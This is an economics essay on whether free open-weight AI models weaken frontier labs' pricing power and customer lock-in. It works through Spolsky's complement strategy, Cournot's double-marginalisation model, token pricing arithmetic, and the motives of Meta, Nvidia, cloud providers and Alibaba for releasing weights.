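# Commoditising complements in AI: whether free open-weight models weaken frontier labs' pricing power and customer lock-in

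## Complements, open weights and what frontier labs sell

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their best models on computers that they or their partners run, and charge for use. A model that customers can reach only as a service like this is called a closed model. Other companies, including Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Training a large model is expensive, but one explanation for giving it away is that a firm that sells something people use alongside AI models will sell more of it when the models are cheap. Economists and software people call this strategy "commoditising the complement". The companies with the most to lose from it are the frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models and earn much of their income by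 selling access to them.

### Substitutes, complements and commodities

A tourist going to Miami needs a flight and a hotel room. These are complements because people use them together, so when fares fall, more people fly and demand for rooms rises. Two airlines on the same route sell substitutes, because a passenger who dislikes one fare can buy the other. If a dozen airlines fly the route and passengers can't tell their seats apart, the seats are a commodity. An airline that charges much more than the flight costs to operate will lose its passengers, so fares fall towards that cost. The lower fares bring more tourists, who fill the hotels and allow them to raise their rates.

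The example of flights and hotels comes from *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay on the Joel on Software site by Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager who ran a small software company. Spolsky asked why large public companies were paying programmers to write software that they then gave away. His answer was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM was becoming a consulting business, and consulting is a complement of business software, so IBM gained from making that software cheap. Microsoft had done something similar two decades earlier, when it licensed its operating system non-exclusively to IBM and then to the hundreds of firms that copied IBM's machine. Personal computers became cheap and interchangeable, and each one needed an operating system.

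Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, collects many more cases and suggests that Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Gwern also explains the strategy's appeal. A firm could secure its position by owning every layer of a product, from hardware to applications, but that takes enormous capital. Dominating one layer while keeping the neighbouring layers crowded with weak competitors is cheaper and can bring in much of the same profit.

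All of this rests on selected examples, and some of Spolsky's fit badly. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, yet it promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace. Netscape published its web browser's code when Microsoft's browser was already free, and Spolsky conceded that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with their programmers. The rule identifies who stands to gain from a free product, but finding out whether a particular firm gave something away for that reason, and whether it made money by doing so, requires looking at the firm's accounts.

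### What open weights give a user

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, and keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also pay a host, a company that runs the model for others, and switch hosts without changing models.

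Closed models are more restrictive on most of these points. OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, states that fine-tuning is closed to new users and that existing users' tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. The page also carries notices from the summer of 2026 about a period when customers lost access to an earlier version, Fable 5, whereas nobody can switch off model weights stored on a customer's own disk.

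Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the training data, so an outsider cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. The licence may also set conditions on use. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but users have to find the computing capacity to run them, which for a large model means racks of expensive chips. Competition between hosts therefore pushes the price of a free model's output towards its serving cost (the computing cost of running a trained model for users), but not below it for long.

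Bare weights also come without technical support or a contract under which a supplier accepts legal liability. Anthropic offers large organisations audit logs, role-based access, a compliance interface and a service ready for the US health-privacy law HIPAA. A company that downloads a model must build such things or buy them from a host. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that this gap protects the lab, because open-weight models narrow the difference in test scores without supplying the integration and support that retain the largest customers. Spolsky made the general point about free software in 2002, arguing that economists count the total price, including the time it takes to install a product, retrain staff and convert existing processes.

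### What frontier labs sell

Frontier labs' basic product is metered access to their models. A customer's software sends text to the model over the internet, through a connection known as an API, and the lab charges by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic puts at roughly four characters or three-quarters of an English word. Labs also sell access through other companies' platforms. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

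Subscriptions are the other main source of income. Claude costs $20 a month on the Pro plan, $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), as updated in December 2026. Anthropic caps weekly use on each plan, because a heavy user could otherwise easily cost more to serve than the plan brings in. The cap on Max is five times that on Pro, and the cap on Ultra is ten times, so all three plans offer the same weekly use per dollar. Pro subscribers pay for Fable by usage, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains, while Max and Ultra include it. Anthropic charges large organisations per seat and also bills their usage at API rates.

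Frontier labs also sell agent products, of which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best known. Each is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages the information it receives and runs it through many steps. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the harness lets the model read files, edit them, run tests and try again. Claude Code comes with every paid Claude plan. OpenAI also bundles its agent with subscriptions. Yotta Labs (2026) reported that in October 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got the GPT-6 Astra model inside Codex.

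These products are large businesses in their own right. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put Claude Code's run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026. A run rate is recent income scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the results, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unusually good 28 days of metered sales is therefore counted 13 times, even if those sales don't recur.

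### How a bill adds up

Labs charge different rates for different tokens. Input tokens are what the model reads, and output tokens are what it writes, including any reasoning it does on the way to an answer. Cache-read tokens are text that the provider has already processed and stored, so that the model can take it up again cheaply. OpenAI calculates a charge by applying the rate for each category and adding up:

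bill = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (cache-read tokens × cache-read price)

The table gives standard list prices in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, except those for the two cheapest OpenAI models, which come from a slightly earlier edition of OpenAI's list.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
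|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In an example from Anthropic, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs $0.58, made up of $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for the hour of running time on Anthropic's hosted agent service. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total drops to about $0.43.

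Long agent sessions are quite different, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every step. In a task of 100 steps, each adding 1,500 tokens of new input and 500 of output, the model re-reads 2,000 tokens at the second step, 4,000 at the third, and so on up to 198,000 at the last. That adds up to 9.9 million re-read tokens, compared with 200,000 new ones. On Opus 5.5 the new input costs $0.60, the output $1.00 and re-reading from the cache $1.98, for a total of $3.58 (ignoring a small surcharge for storing text in the cache). At the ordinary input price, the re-reading alone would have cost $39.60.

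The cache-read price is the least conspicuous part of the price list, but it can determine what a customer pays. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical input and output prices, yet the same 100 steps cost $5.18 on Fable and $7.16 on Astra. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, data scientist Max Woolf (2026) says cache reads make up 96 to 99% of "total token expenditure" when agents write code. That is plausible as a share of tokens (98% in the example) but too high as a share of money, since cache reads make up only 55% of the Opus bill above.

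List prices are misleading in other ways too. Both labs charge half price for work that can wait and double for faster output, and Anthropic negotiates discounts with large customers case by case. Models also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a job. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as needing fewer tokens and retries to complete tasks. This is a seller's claim, but the reasoning is sound, because a model that costs twice as much per token but uses a third as many tokens is cheaper overall.

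### Pricing power and lock-in

Pricing power is a firm's ability to keep its price above serving cost without losing so many customers that its profit falls. A convenient measure is the margin as a share of the price:

(price − serving cost) / price

If a lab charges $4 for a million tokens that cost it $1 to serve, it keeps 75 cents of each dollar after serving costs, a margin of 0.75. If a free rival forces the price down to $2 while the cost stays at $1, the margin falls to 0.5. But if better chips and software have meanwhile cut the serving cost to $0.50, the lab can charge $2 and still keep 75 cents of each dollar. Price cuts, including the steep ones both labs made in 2026, are therefore weak evidence of lost pricing power unless we also know how costs changed. The margin also excludes training costs, so a lab can keep 75 cents of each dollar after serving and still lose money overall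 if new models cost more to develop than those margins bring in.

A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a provider even though a rival offers better value. Switching costs are the money, work and risk involved in moving. Say a company pays a lab $100,000 a year, a rival would do the same work equally well for $70,000, and moving would cost $50,000 in rewriting and testing. Moving would lose the company $20,000 over one year but save it $10,000 over two, so the company is locked in if it plans only one year ahead, but not if it plans two years ahead. A customer that stays because the model is the best value available is not locked in, even though the sales figures look the same.

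Spolsky thought small differences could stop people from switching products. StarOffice, a rival to Microsoft Office, had trouble winning users even though it was free, and Spolsky avoided a browser he preferred because one keyboard shortcut was different. A hard drive, by contrast, could be moved from an IBM computer to a Dell and still work. Informed observers disagree about whether switching AI models is more like switching applications or hard drives. Woolf finds it trivial to try another model, either by using a toggle in a harness that accepts several or by changing a line of text in a program. PitchBook's analysts argue that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that they would keep it even if they swapped the model.

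Free models could weaken the frontier labs in two ways. They could force the labs to charge less, relative to serving costs, than they otherwise could, and they could make it easier for customers to leave. Either can happen without the other. A programmer who could switch models in a minute may keep paying a high price because no free model does the job as well. A bank that would need a year to switch may still see its bill fall if the lab cuts its prices for everyone to win new customers.

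## Why a firm gains when another firm's product becomes free

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a theory that makes it possible to work out how much a firm gains when a complement of its product becomes free.

### Two monopolists

Cournot's example was brass, which manufacturers make from copper and zinc. He imagined one firm controlling all the copper and another all the zinc. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, restates the theory in modern notation. Take two products, A and B, that customers always use together, one unit of each. Each has a single seller and costs nothing to produce. Customers care only about the total price, and the number of pairs they buy is

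q = 100 − pA − pB

A's owner earns pA × q. If it raises its price by a dollar, it collects about a dollar more from each of its q customers but loses one customer, who was paying pA. Raising the price pays until those two amounts are equal, which happens when q = pA, or

pA = (100 − pB) / 2

By the same reasoning, B's owner earns the most by charging (100 − pA) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each firm charges $33.33. The pair then costs $66.67, about 33 customers buy it, and each firm earns about $1,111.

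If B becomes free, A's best price rises to $50. Fifty customers buy, and A's owner earns $2,500. The increase of $1,389 is the most that A's owner would pay to make B free, or the most it would pay each year if the figures are annual.

Most of the gain to A's owner is profit that B's owner used to collect. The two firms together earned $2,222 before, and A's owner alone earns $2,500 afterwards, so $1,111 of its gain came from B's owner and only $278 is new. Spolsky's explanation, that a cheaper complement brings in more customers, accounts only for the smaller part. The new profit comes from ending double marginalisation, in which each monopolist adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Charles Ellet, an American engineer, noticed the same problem in 1839 and calculated that splitting a canal or railway line between two companies would raise the toll by a third.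 The pair in the example also costs a third more under two owners than under one.

The result doesn't depend on a straight-line demand curve. Linnemer shows that when n monopolists each sell one part of a product, their combined margin as a share of the total price is n/ε, where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the total price rises by 1%. A single owner's margin would be 1/ε. But the order in which firms set prices matters. If B's owner can commit to its price first, it will charge $50, and A's owner will then maximise its profit by charging $25, earning $625. Making B free would then be worth $1,875 to A's owner.

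Real firms may avoid this problem by negotiating. *Double marginalization in the pricing of complements* (Alexandrov, Pittman and Ukhaneva, 2025) compares what American railroads charged to carry coal on routes owned by one railroad with what they charged on routes split between two, where Cournot's theory predicts a higher total price. An earlier version, *Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads*, reports that the split routes were no more expensive. But even when bargaining removes the inefficiency, A's owner still gains if B becomes free. If the two owners agreed on a total price of $50 and shared the profit equally, each would earn $1,250, and a free B would be worth another $1,250 to A's owner.

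### When the free product costs money to run

Open weights remove the developer's markup but leave the serving cost. Suppose each unit of B costs $20 to serve. If only one firm sells B, it will charge $46.67, A's owner will charge $26.67, and each will earn $711, even though only B's seller bears the serving cost. In *Competing Complements*, Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie (2007) trace this result to Cournot. Both firms sell to the same customers and lose the same number of them for the same price increase, so they end up with equal margins.

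If B's weights become free and hosts compete its price down to $20, A's owner will charge $40, sell 40 units and earn $1,600, which is $889 more than before. For any serving cost c below $100, the gain is

(100 − c)²/4 − (100 − c)²/9 = 5(100 − c)²/36

At a serving cost of $50, the gain is $347, a quarter of what it was when B cost nothing to run. A's owner also benefits when serving becomes cheaper, even if no one releases another model. If hosts sell B at cost, a fall in that cost from $20 to $10 raises A's profit from $1,600 to $2,025.

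The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing B and updating it. When a layer of an industry becomes a commodity, the firms in it may earn too little to pay for research. Gwern notes that Apple has had to lend its hardware suppliers money to develop the materials and manufacturing methods it wanted. A firm that makes B free may have to keep paying for new versions.

### Insurance against a dominant supplier

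A firm sometimes funds a free complement even though the existing one is cheap, because the existing one's seller may become a competitor. Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, begin with the ordinary case of a games console maker. If competition among game makers gives each console buyer $100 of value, and a monopoly in games would give only $70, the console maker loses up to $30 per console when someone monopolises games. But they also warn that a game maker may start selling consoles itself. It knows the market, and it has less to fear from a price war than other entrants do, because cheaper consoles would increase sales of its games. Something similar happened in American television, where film studios supplied programmes to the broadcasting networks. When the rules separating studios from networks ended, the studios created three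 networks of their own.

A dominant seller of B can hurt a firm that sells A without entering that firm's market. It can raise the price of B or give better terms to one of the firm's rivals. According to Gwern, Google raised the price of its maps service, which led Microsoft, Facebook and others to support the free alternative OpenStreetMap.

Suppose B is already free and A's owner earns $2,500 a year, but one firm might gain control of B. The table gives invented odds for what that firm might do, assuming it does at most one of these things.

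| What B's owner might do | Chance in a year | Loss to A's owner | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the monopoly price | 20% | $1,389 | $278 |
| Favour a rival of A | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Enter A's market and take all its profit | 5% | $2,500 | $125 |

The expected loss, which is the sum of each chance multiplied by its loss, is $503. A's owner would spend up to that much a year on a free version of B that removed the danger completely, but only about $251 on one that halved each chance.

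Nobody can observe these probabilities, so a firm can defend almost any spending as insurance after the fact. The explanation is more convincing when the firm had a particular threat in mind at the time. Gwern's survey includes two such cases. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for putting graphics on the screen, because it feared that Sun's rival system would become the standard. Valve, which runs the Steam games shop, backed Linux as a fallback after Microsoft executives reportedly threatened to push Steam off Windows.

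### Where the gain shrinks or disappears

People rarely need two products in fixed proportion. For example, a Windows media player requires Windows, which is useful on its own. Chen and Nalebuff (2006), in *One-Way Essential Complements*, studied pairs like this, in which customers can use A alone but need A to use B. Suppose customers' valuations of A are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and their valuations of B are spread the same way but unrelated to their valuations of A. Chen and Nalebuff's formulas then imply that A's owner earns $34 per potential customer when B has its own monopolist and $54 when B is free, a gain of 59%, compared with 125% in Cournot's case.

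The results are still discouraging for B's owner. If B costs nothing to supply and nobody values it at more than about two-thirds of the highest value anyone puts on A, even a firm that owned both would give B away and make its profit on A. A's owner therefore has no reason to pay more for B's business than it would cost to build a free substitute. If B does cost something to supply, a firm that owned both would never sell it below that cost, so in theory A's owner has a reason to remove B's markup but not to cover B's running costs.

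A free product also has to be good enough to compete with paid ones. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues considered Microsoft and two makers of Windows-compatible processors, Intel and the less highly regarded AMD. Competition between the chipmakers helps Microsoft if buyers see their chips as close in quality. If buyers see a large gap, and Microsoft expects to earn a lot from selling upgrades later, Microsoft can end up worse off than if Intel had no rival. In that case Microsoft prices Windows low to win users, and Intel responds by charging more for its chips while AMD serves the cheap end of the market. A firm also gains little if B's sellers already compete hard. Kadner-Graziano, writing for ProMarket about mergers between sellers of complements, points out that Cournot assumed monopolists, whose high prices leave plenty of room for cuts.

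Competition in product A's own market can eliminate the gain from a free complement, B. If ten firms sell identical versions of A at cost, a free B brings them more customers but no profit. Stability AI was in roughly this position. It paid to develop the Stable Diffusion image generators and released their weights, but few customers wanted its hosting or custom fine-tuning. According to Gwern, the gains went to cut-rate hosts, hobbyists and specialised services such as NovelAI.

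A firm that already sells both A and B has nothing to gain from ending double marginalisation, because it can set the most profitable total price itself. If it also sells B to people who don't buy A, giving B away loses that income. A free product can also replace the one it was meant to help sell. Gwern says of Google's search advertising that "AI is a complement right up until it's a substitute", since people who get an answer from a model may never see the advertisements. Keeping control of B can also help the firm charge more to customers who will pay more. Farrell and Weiser suggest that cable companies may have resisted streaming video over their own broadband lines because it threatened their premium channels.

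Several firms may benefit from the same free product. Chipmakers, cloud companies and advertisers can all gain from cheap AI models, and each would prefer that another paid for them. In a simple example, three products, A1, A2 and B, are used together, and each is sold by a different monopolist with no costs. Each firm charges $25 and earns $625. If B becomes free, the other two charge $33.33 and earn $1,111 each, a gain of $486. If a free B costs $700 to develop, neither would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $972. If it costs $400, either could profitably pay for it, but would keep only $86 of its gain while the other kept all $486, so both may wait for the other to pay.

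Companies that benefit from a free product sometimes share the cost of making it. In 2022 Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and the navigation company TomTom set up Overture Maps with the Linux Foundation, after years of separate support for OpenStreetMap had failed to produce an adequate rival to Google's maps. In other cases the firm that pays for the software comes into conflict with firms that profit from it. Elastic developed the search software Elasticsearch, gave away its core and charged for extras such as security. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service on its cloud. When Elastic shifted more of its work to restricted code, Amazon, Netflix and Expedia launched their own free version in 2019.

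### Who profited from free software

IBM's support for Linux, a free operating system it did not own, is the best-documented success. Ch@nnelWeb's *Gerstner* reported that IBM's chairman, Louis Gerstner, was betting $1 billion that Linux could overtake Windows NT, Microsoft's system for servers and business computers. IBM sold servers, consulting and middleware, the software that connects business applications to databases and networks. It also had a defensive motive. Linux Today's *IBM Stays the Course as Linux Strategy Bears Fruit* noted that IBM paid Microsoft a royalty on every Windows machine it shipped and had lost control of PC standards.

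The head of IBM's server business said that sales of software and systems had recouped most of its $1 billion Linux investment within a year (Shankland, 2002, *IBM: Linux investment nearly recouped*). For 2002, eWEEK reported $1 billion in revenue from Linux-based hardware, software and services, which IBM declined to break down. But these are sales rather than profits, and some of the customers would presumably have bought IBM machines with another operating system. Much of the investment was also ordinary business spending, on advertising, staff training and making IBM's own products work with Linux. IBM's overall accounts provide better evidence. Schonfeld (2002) reported that software made up 15% of IBM's revenue in 2001 but a third of its gross profit, so IBM did have a high-margin product to sell alongside a free operating system. IBM later committed another $1 billion to Linux, much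 of it for its own Power servers (Linux Pro Magazine, *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux*), so its managers evidently thought the first investment was worthwhile.

IBM had done much worse with the personal computer. In the early 1980s it published the machine's technical interfaces so that other companies would make cheap memory cards, drives and printers for it, but the same documents helped competitors copy the whole computer. IBM later tried and failed to regain control with a patented design, and in 1998 alone it lost over $1 billion on PCs. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues report that by 2004 Intel and Microsoft were earning more than $15 billion in profit, while the three largest PC makers were earning roughly $2.5 billion from PCs. The Intel and Microsoft figure includes businesses other than PCs, but the gap is too wide for those businesses to explain all of it.

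Netscape let individuals use its web browser free, charged companies for it, and hoped to make money from server software. Microsoft then gave its own browser, Internet Explorer, to everyone. Jon Mittelhauser, a Netscape co-founder whom Gwern quotes, recalled that this undercut the whole business. Netscape's server software also did poorly, and AOL, Netscape's new owner, eventually dropped it. For Microsoft, a free browser made Windows more valuable, as Chen and Nalebuff's theory predicts. It also helped protect Windows from Netscape, because programs that ran inside Netscape's browser could have run on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. American courts found that Microsoft had campaigned to shut Netscape's browser out of the market, so the zero price was only part of the reason Microsoft won. Mittelhauser thought both companies had missed the real opportunity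 in websites such as Google and Yahoo.

Sun sold computers, so it made sense for the company to fund free office and desktop software. But Java worked against this policy by threatening to push the price of Sun's computers down to cost. In Cournot's model, a firm that sells its product at cost gains nothing when a complement becomes free. Sun declined, and Oracle bought it in 2009, though Java was probably not the only cause of the decline.

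Google gives phone makers the Android operating system free and earns money from advertising and a cut of app sales. Phone makers ended up selling similar devices at thin margins, and the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage Gwern quotes, described car executives' fear of becoming the next "handset makers" while software companies took the profit. Google doesn't publish separate accounts for Android, so outsiders can't tell how much of Google's advertising profit depends on Android. Apple made very large profits from phones without sharing its operating system with other phone makers, so a company with a sufficiently attractive product may not need to make anyone else's product free.

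Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, argues that free software moved profits around the industry without eliminating them. The firms that gained controlled a bottleneck, such as distribution, infrastructure or the relationship with customers, and often had not written the software themselves. Amazon built cloud services on free databases and search programs it didn't own, and Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud. Taboga cautions that open-weight models, unlike volunteer projects, come from expensive training runs that companies pay for. Linux could survive the loss of any one sponsor because many others maintained it, but a free AI model will soon fall behind if its developer stops training new versions and no other firm is willing to pay for a successor.

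## Who gives models away, and what they earn from it

A developer that releases free models has to pay to develop each one, so it needs either a way to earn the money back or patient investors. Meta, Nvidia and the cloud companies own large businesses that could gain from cheap models. Four Chinese specialist labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, have no other business of that size, yet they have released some of the strongest open-weight models.

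### Meta

Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Better AI models could increase that income by helping advertisers make and place advertisements, or giving people more reasons to use Meta's apps. Advantage+, Meta's tool for automatically choosing an advertisement's audience, placement and budget, had a run rate above $75 billion. Advertisers would presumably have bought much of that advertising without it, but even a 1% increase in Meta's advertising income would add about $2.4 billion a year.

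Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the business case for free models in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. He expected outside developers to improve an open model in ways Meta could use. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike the closed labs, didn't sell access to models, so giving Llama away didn't reduce its sales.

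Meta has reason to worry about running its assistant on a rival's model. The rival could raise the price, hold back the newest version or restrict what the assistant did. Depending on the contract, the rival might also see what people asked, which is valuable information for an advertising company. And a rival with a popular assistant of its own could draw people away from Facebook and Instagram, leaving Meta with less attention to sell to advertisers.

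Meta could avoid depending on a rival by training a model and keeping it private, so publishing the weights helps only if it brings some further benefit. Outsiders might make the model cheaper to run, or the free model might take sales from rivals, leaving them less money to compete with Meta.

Meta has since tried keeping its main model private. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company would need to be careful about what it released, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights. In July it added a paid tier for developers, which *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) described as part of a search for ways to make money from AI. During those months, Meta had its independence without giving away its main model.

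In an essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg promised to resume open releases. He thought the main danger was that one company or government would control the most powerful AI. He wanted everyone to have free or affordable access, with paying users bidding for computing power in a "dynamic auction mechanism", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, the same day. PPC Land found that the 6,542-word essay never mentioned advertising, so it is poor evidence about how Meta expects free models to pay for themselves. It does offer one useful business judgement, that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

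Meta's October releases were consistent with that judgement, since Meta charged for its latest models and gave away one based on a version about two months old. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes as the company's most capable models. Developers pay to use Wonder through Meta's API, while Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding agent, Muse Code, according to *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026). On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a free model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for any one token. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2, which came out in August. Meta had already replaced 1.2 with Muse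 Spark 1.3, and in September it would not say whether it would release the weights of 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

One of Zuckerberg's arguments from 2024 is weaker now that Meta sells access to models, because a developer who would have paid Meta for Muse Spark can get a very similar model from another host. Meta also has more reason to want that income than before. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $31.08 billion on capital projects and had only $784 million of free cash flow, according to PPC Land.

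Meta also cannot see how people use a model when they run it elsewhere, and it evidently values that information enough to sell computing cheaply in exchange for it. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, provided that customers let Meta train on whatever they send and receive. The 100-step coding task that costs $3.58 on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.02 at those rates, even with no discount for cached text.

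The benefit from outside developers is harder to measure. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists support for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and outside work on any of these could make Meta's own computing cheaper or widen its choice of suppliers. This benefit can't be measured from Meta's advertising income, because better models would raise that income whether or not outsiders could download them. The insurance motive explains why Meta trains models at all, but hopes of outside improvements, pressure on rivals and reputation better explain why it releases slightly old ones, at a time when doing so loses it few sales.

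### Nvidia

Nvidia has a simpler reason to want free models. It designs the chips that most AI companies use, and every model needs chips, whoever trained it. If model output becomes cheaper, people will use more of it, and the companies hosting models will need more chips. Nvidia also meets the main condition for profiting from a cheap complement, since it earns high margins and has few close competitors.

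Nvidia's own open-weight family is called Nemotron. *Wired* reported in March 2026, citing Nvidia's filings, that the company would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, or $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of gross profit from each dollar of sales, it needs $7.4 billion a year in extra sales to recover that. This is between 3% and 4% of the roughly $216 billion it sold in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia can also use its models to test new chips and software, which may justify part of the spending even if the models bring in no customers.

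It's less clear that Nemotron does much to push down the price of closed models. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of agents, while Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, according to results that Meta published and Riley reported. Meta chose the comparison, but few customers would drop a frontier model for one that performs so much worse. Nemotron may help Nvidia more because other companies can learn from it how to build models. Nvidia publishes much of the training data and many of its methods along with the weights, and companies that use them will probably train on Nvidia's chips.

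Free models can also protect Nvidia from its largest customers. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips made by Google and Amazon. If a few companies ran all the world's models, each could afford to develop an alternative to Nvidia's chips, or could bargain hard over prices. Free models let smaller buyers run models too, such as a small host or a bank with its own data centre, and these buyers can't do either.

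Nvidia would still lose if free models badly damaged the frontier labs, which it has invested in and which pay for huge amounts of computing. It gains most when free models bring in new users and the labs keep growing. Nvidia has no reason to discourage companies from hosting its models, since hosts buy its chips, and its open model licence sets no revenue limit above which a host must negotiate. The licence also lets users distribute modified versions under their own terms and requires credit in some cases.

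### Cloud companies and Alibaba

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, so they can earn money from a free model without having trained it. Customers can download Muse Spark Open through all three companies' clouds, which also sell Claude. How much the companies gain from free models depends on how much extra computing customers buy. Suppose a cloud company earns $10 in profit from running a customer's work, and a lab pays it another $10 for selling a closed model. If the customer switches to a free model, the cloud company loses the lab's $10, and the customer would have to double its use to make up the difference.

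The three companies have other reasons to be cautious. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so a price war that hurt the labs would reduce the value of those stakes. Google also sells access to its own closed Gemini models. All three can host whatever Meta or a Chinese lab releases, so each can get most of the benefit of free models while others pay for the training. Amazon benefited from Elasticsearch in the same way.

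Alibaba has done more of the training itself. It runs China's largest cloud business and has released many open-weight models under the name Qwen. A developer who learns to use Qwen may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it, but can just as easily rent someone else's. Outside China, many companies will already have a contract with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Alibaba has responded by keeping some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. The newsletter Interconnected describes an arrangement in which customers could get the most advanced Qwen model only from Alibaba's cloud, which brought in revenue and got them used to the platform. The free models serve partly as samples. This fits the complement explanation better than giving everything away would, because rival clouds can't benefit from a model available only on Alibaba's.

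### Which firms opened their models before 2025

The behaviour of a few well-known companies can mislead, so it's useful to have a larger sample. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studied 86 language models from a catalogue kept at Stanford University, all with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge marked out of 100. Habibi measured each model's lead, meaning its score minus that of the best open model available when it came out, and estimated an equation of the form

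chance of release = a + b × lead + c × (developer's characteristics) + error

Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model for each 10-point lead it had over the best open model. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release a model than other organisations. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which Habibi groups as "Big Tech", were 21 percentage points more likely to release one than other for-profit firms. By these estimates, a start-up with a 20-point lead is about 38 percentage points less likely to release its model than a non-profit with no lead, while a Big Tech company with the same 20-point lead is only 17 percentage points less likely.

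The Big Tech estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 39 points. Strong models are also overrepresented in the sample, because weaker ones often had no MMLU score. The equation gives a small model that Google released the same weight as a flagship that it kept closed.

In Habibi's explanation, which differs from Cournot's, a developer can either earn money at once by selling access to its model or release the model and let outsiders improve it, which helps every product the developer builds it into. A small firm with few such products does better by selling access. A firm that owned nearly all the products would have so many engineers of its own that outside help would add little. Release is most attractive to firms in between, a group that seems to include even the largest technology companies. In the patents Habibi examined,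 Meta's work on language generation touched 11% of the technical categories linked to that field, Microsoft's 12% and IBM's 25%. Zuckerberg's remarks in 2023 fit this account, since he planned to put generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect much near-term revenue from LLaMA.

The explanation works only if outsiders respond to a release. Habibi compared the weekly activity of language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with that of contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. The researchers became significantly more active after Meta gave them LLaMA in February 2023. However, ChatGPT had come out only three months earlier and interest in language models was growing quickly, so LLaMA may not have caused much of the increase. Habibi acknowledges this difficulty. Even if LLaMA did cause it, Meta benefits less from more research in general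 than from research it can use.

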